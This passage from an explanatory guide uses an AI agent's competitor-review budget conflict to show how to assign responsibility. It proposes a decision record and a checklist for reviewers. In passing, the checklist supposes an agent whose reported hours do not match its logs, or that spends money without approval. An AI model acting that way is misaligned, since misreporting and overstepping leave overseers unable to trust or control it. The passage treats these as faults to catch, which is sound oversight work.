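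*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees that a group judging options on several criteria can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility only if a single member makes the decision. The result doesn't cover every kind of joint decision, but it is a reason for the manager and her sales director to agree on which of them settles the split.

The people who need a remedy may be outside the chain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that outsiders rarely got notice of an agent's action or a way to challenge it, even when its effects on them were plain. So a sales team that relies on the review should also know whom to contact about a mistake.

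### A decision record

The scope note gives the manager what she needs in the morning, and a decision record gives a fuller account to anyone who examines the choice later. Five fields should be enough, though this design is a judgement, not an established standard. The agent fills in the first four before it does any work that rules out a split, and the fifth when it delivers the review.

| Field | Entry for the competitor review |
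|---|---|
| 1. Conflict | Twenty full reviews need 160 hours, and the budget is 40. The manager answered "both", then did not reply to a choice between two deliverables by 7 pm. |
| 2. Authority | The manager approved 40 hours and no purchases. The operations director is responsible for the agent. |
| 3. Options | Wide, Narrow and Mixed, with the estimated scores for each and what each leaves out. |
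| 4. Choice and reason | Mixed, because it has the smallest maximum regret. The five main competitors are those that took the most customers last year. Recorded at 9 pm. |
| 5. Result and repair | Hours spent on each competitor, taken from the logs. A full review of any of the fifteen needs seven more hours, which the operations director can approve. |

A reviewer should read the first four fields before learning what went wrong. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment, recipients took 1.31 points from a delegator when the delegate chose unfairly and 0.24 when the delegate chose fairly, although the delegator had done the same thing both times. A reviewer who already knows about the lost contract may likewise judge the split by its outcome.

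The reviewer can then work through the record in order:

1. Check the conflict against the manager's messages, to confirm that she saw the shortfall and had a chance to choose.
2. Check that the agent stayed within its authority.
3. Ask whether the options left out a better split that the agent could have known about at 9 pm.
4. Check that the reason supports the choice, and that the agent recorded it before doing the work.
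5. Compare the stated hours with the logs, and decide who should make the repair.

The reviewer's findings determine who has to act. If the hours don't match the logs, the company should correct the report and tell the developer. If the agent spent money without approval, the company should tighten its permissions. If the record is sound and the manager ignored a clear scope note, she is responsible for the pricing decision.

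In the hospital case, suppose the logs match and the agent stayed within its authority. The reviewer notices that the rule for choosing five competitors, which was based on last year's lost customers, could not have picked out one that cut its prices last month. The split was still reasonable given what the agent knew, but the rule needs to change. The operations director approves the seven hours and tells the agent to check every competitor for recent price changes before it picks five next time.
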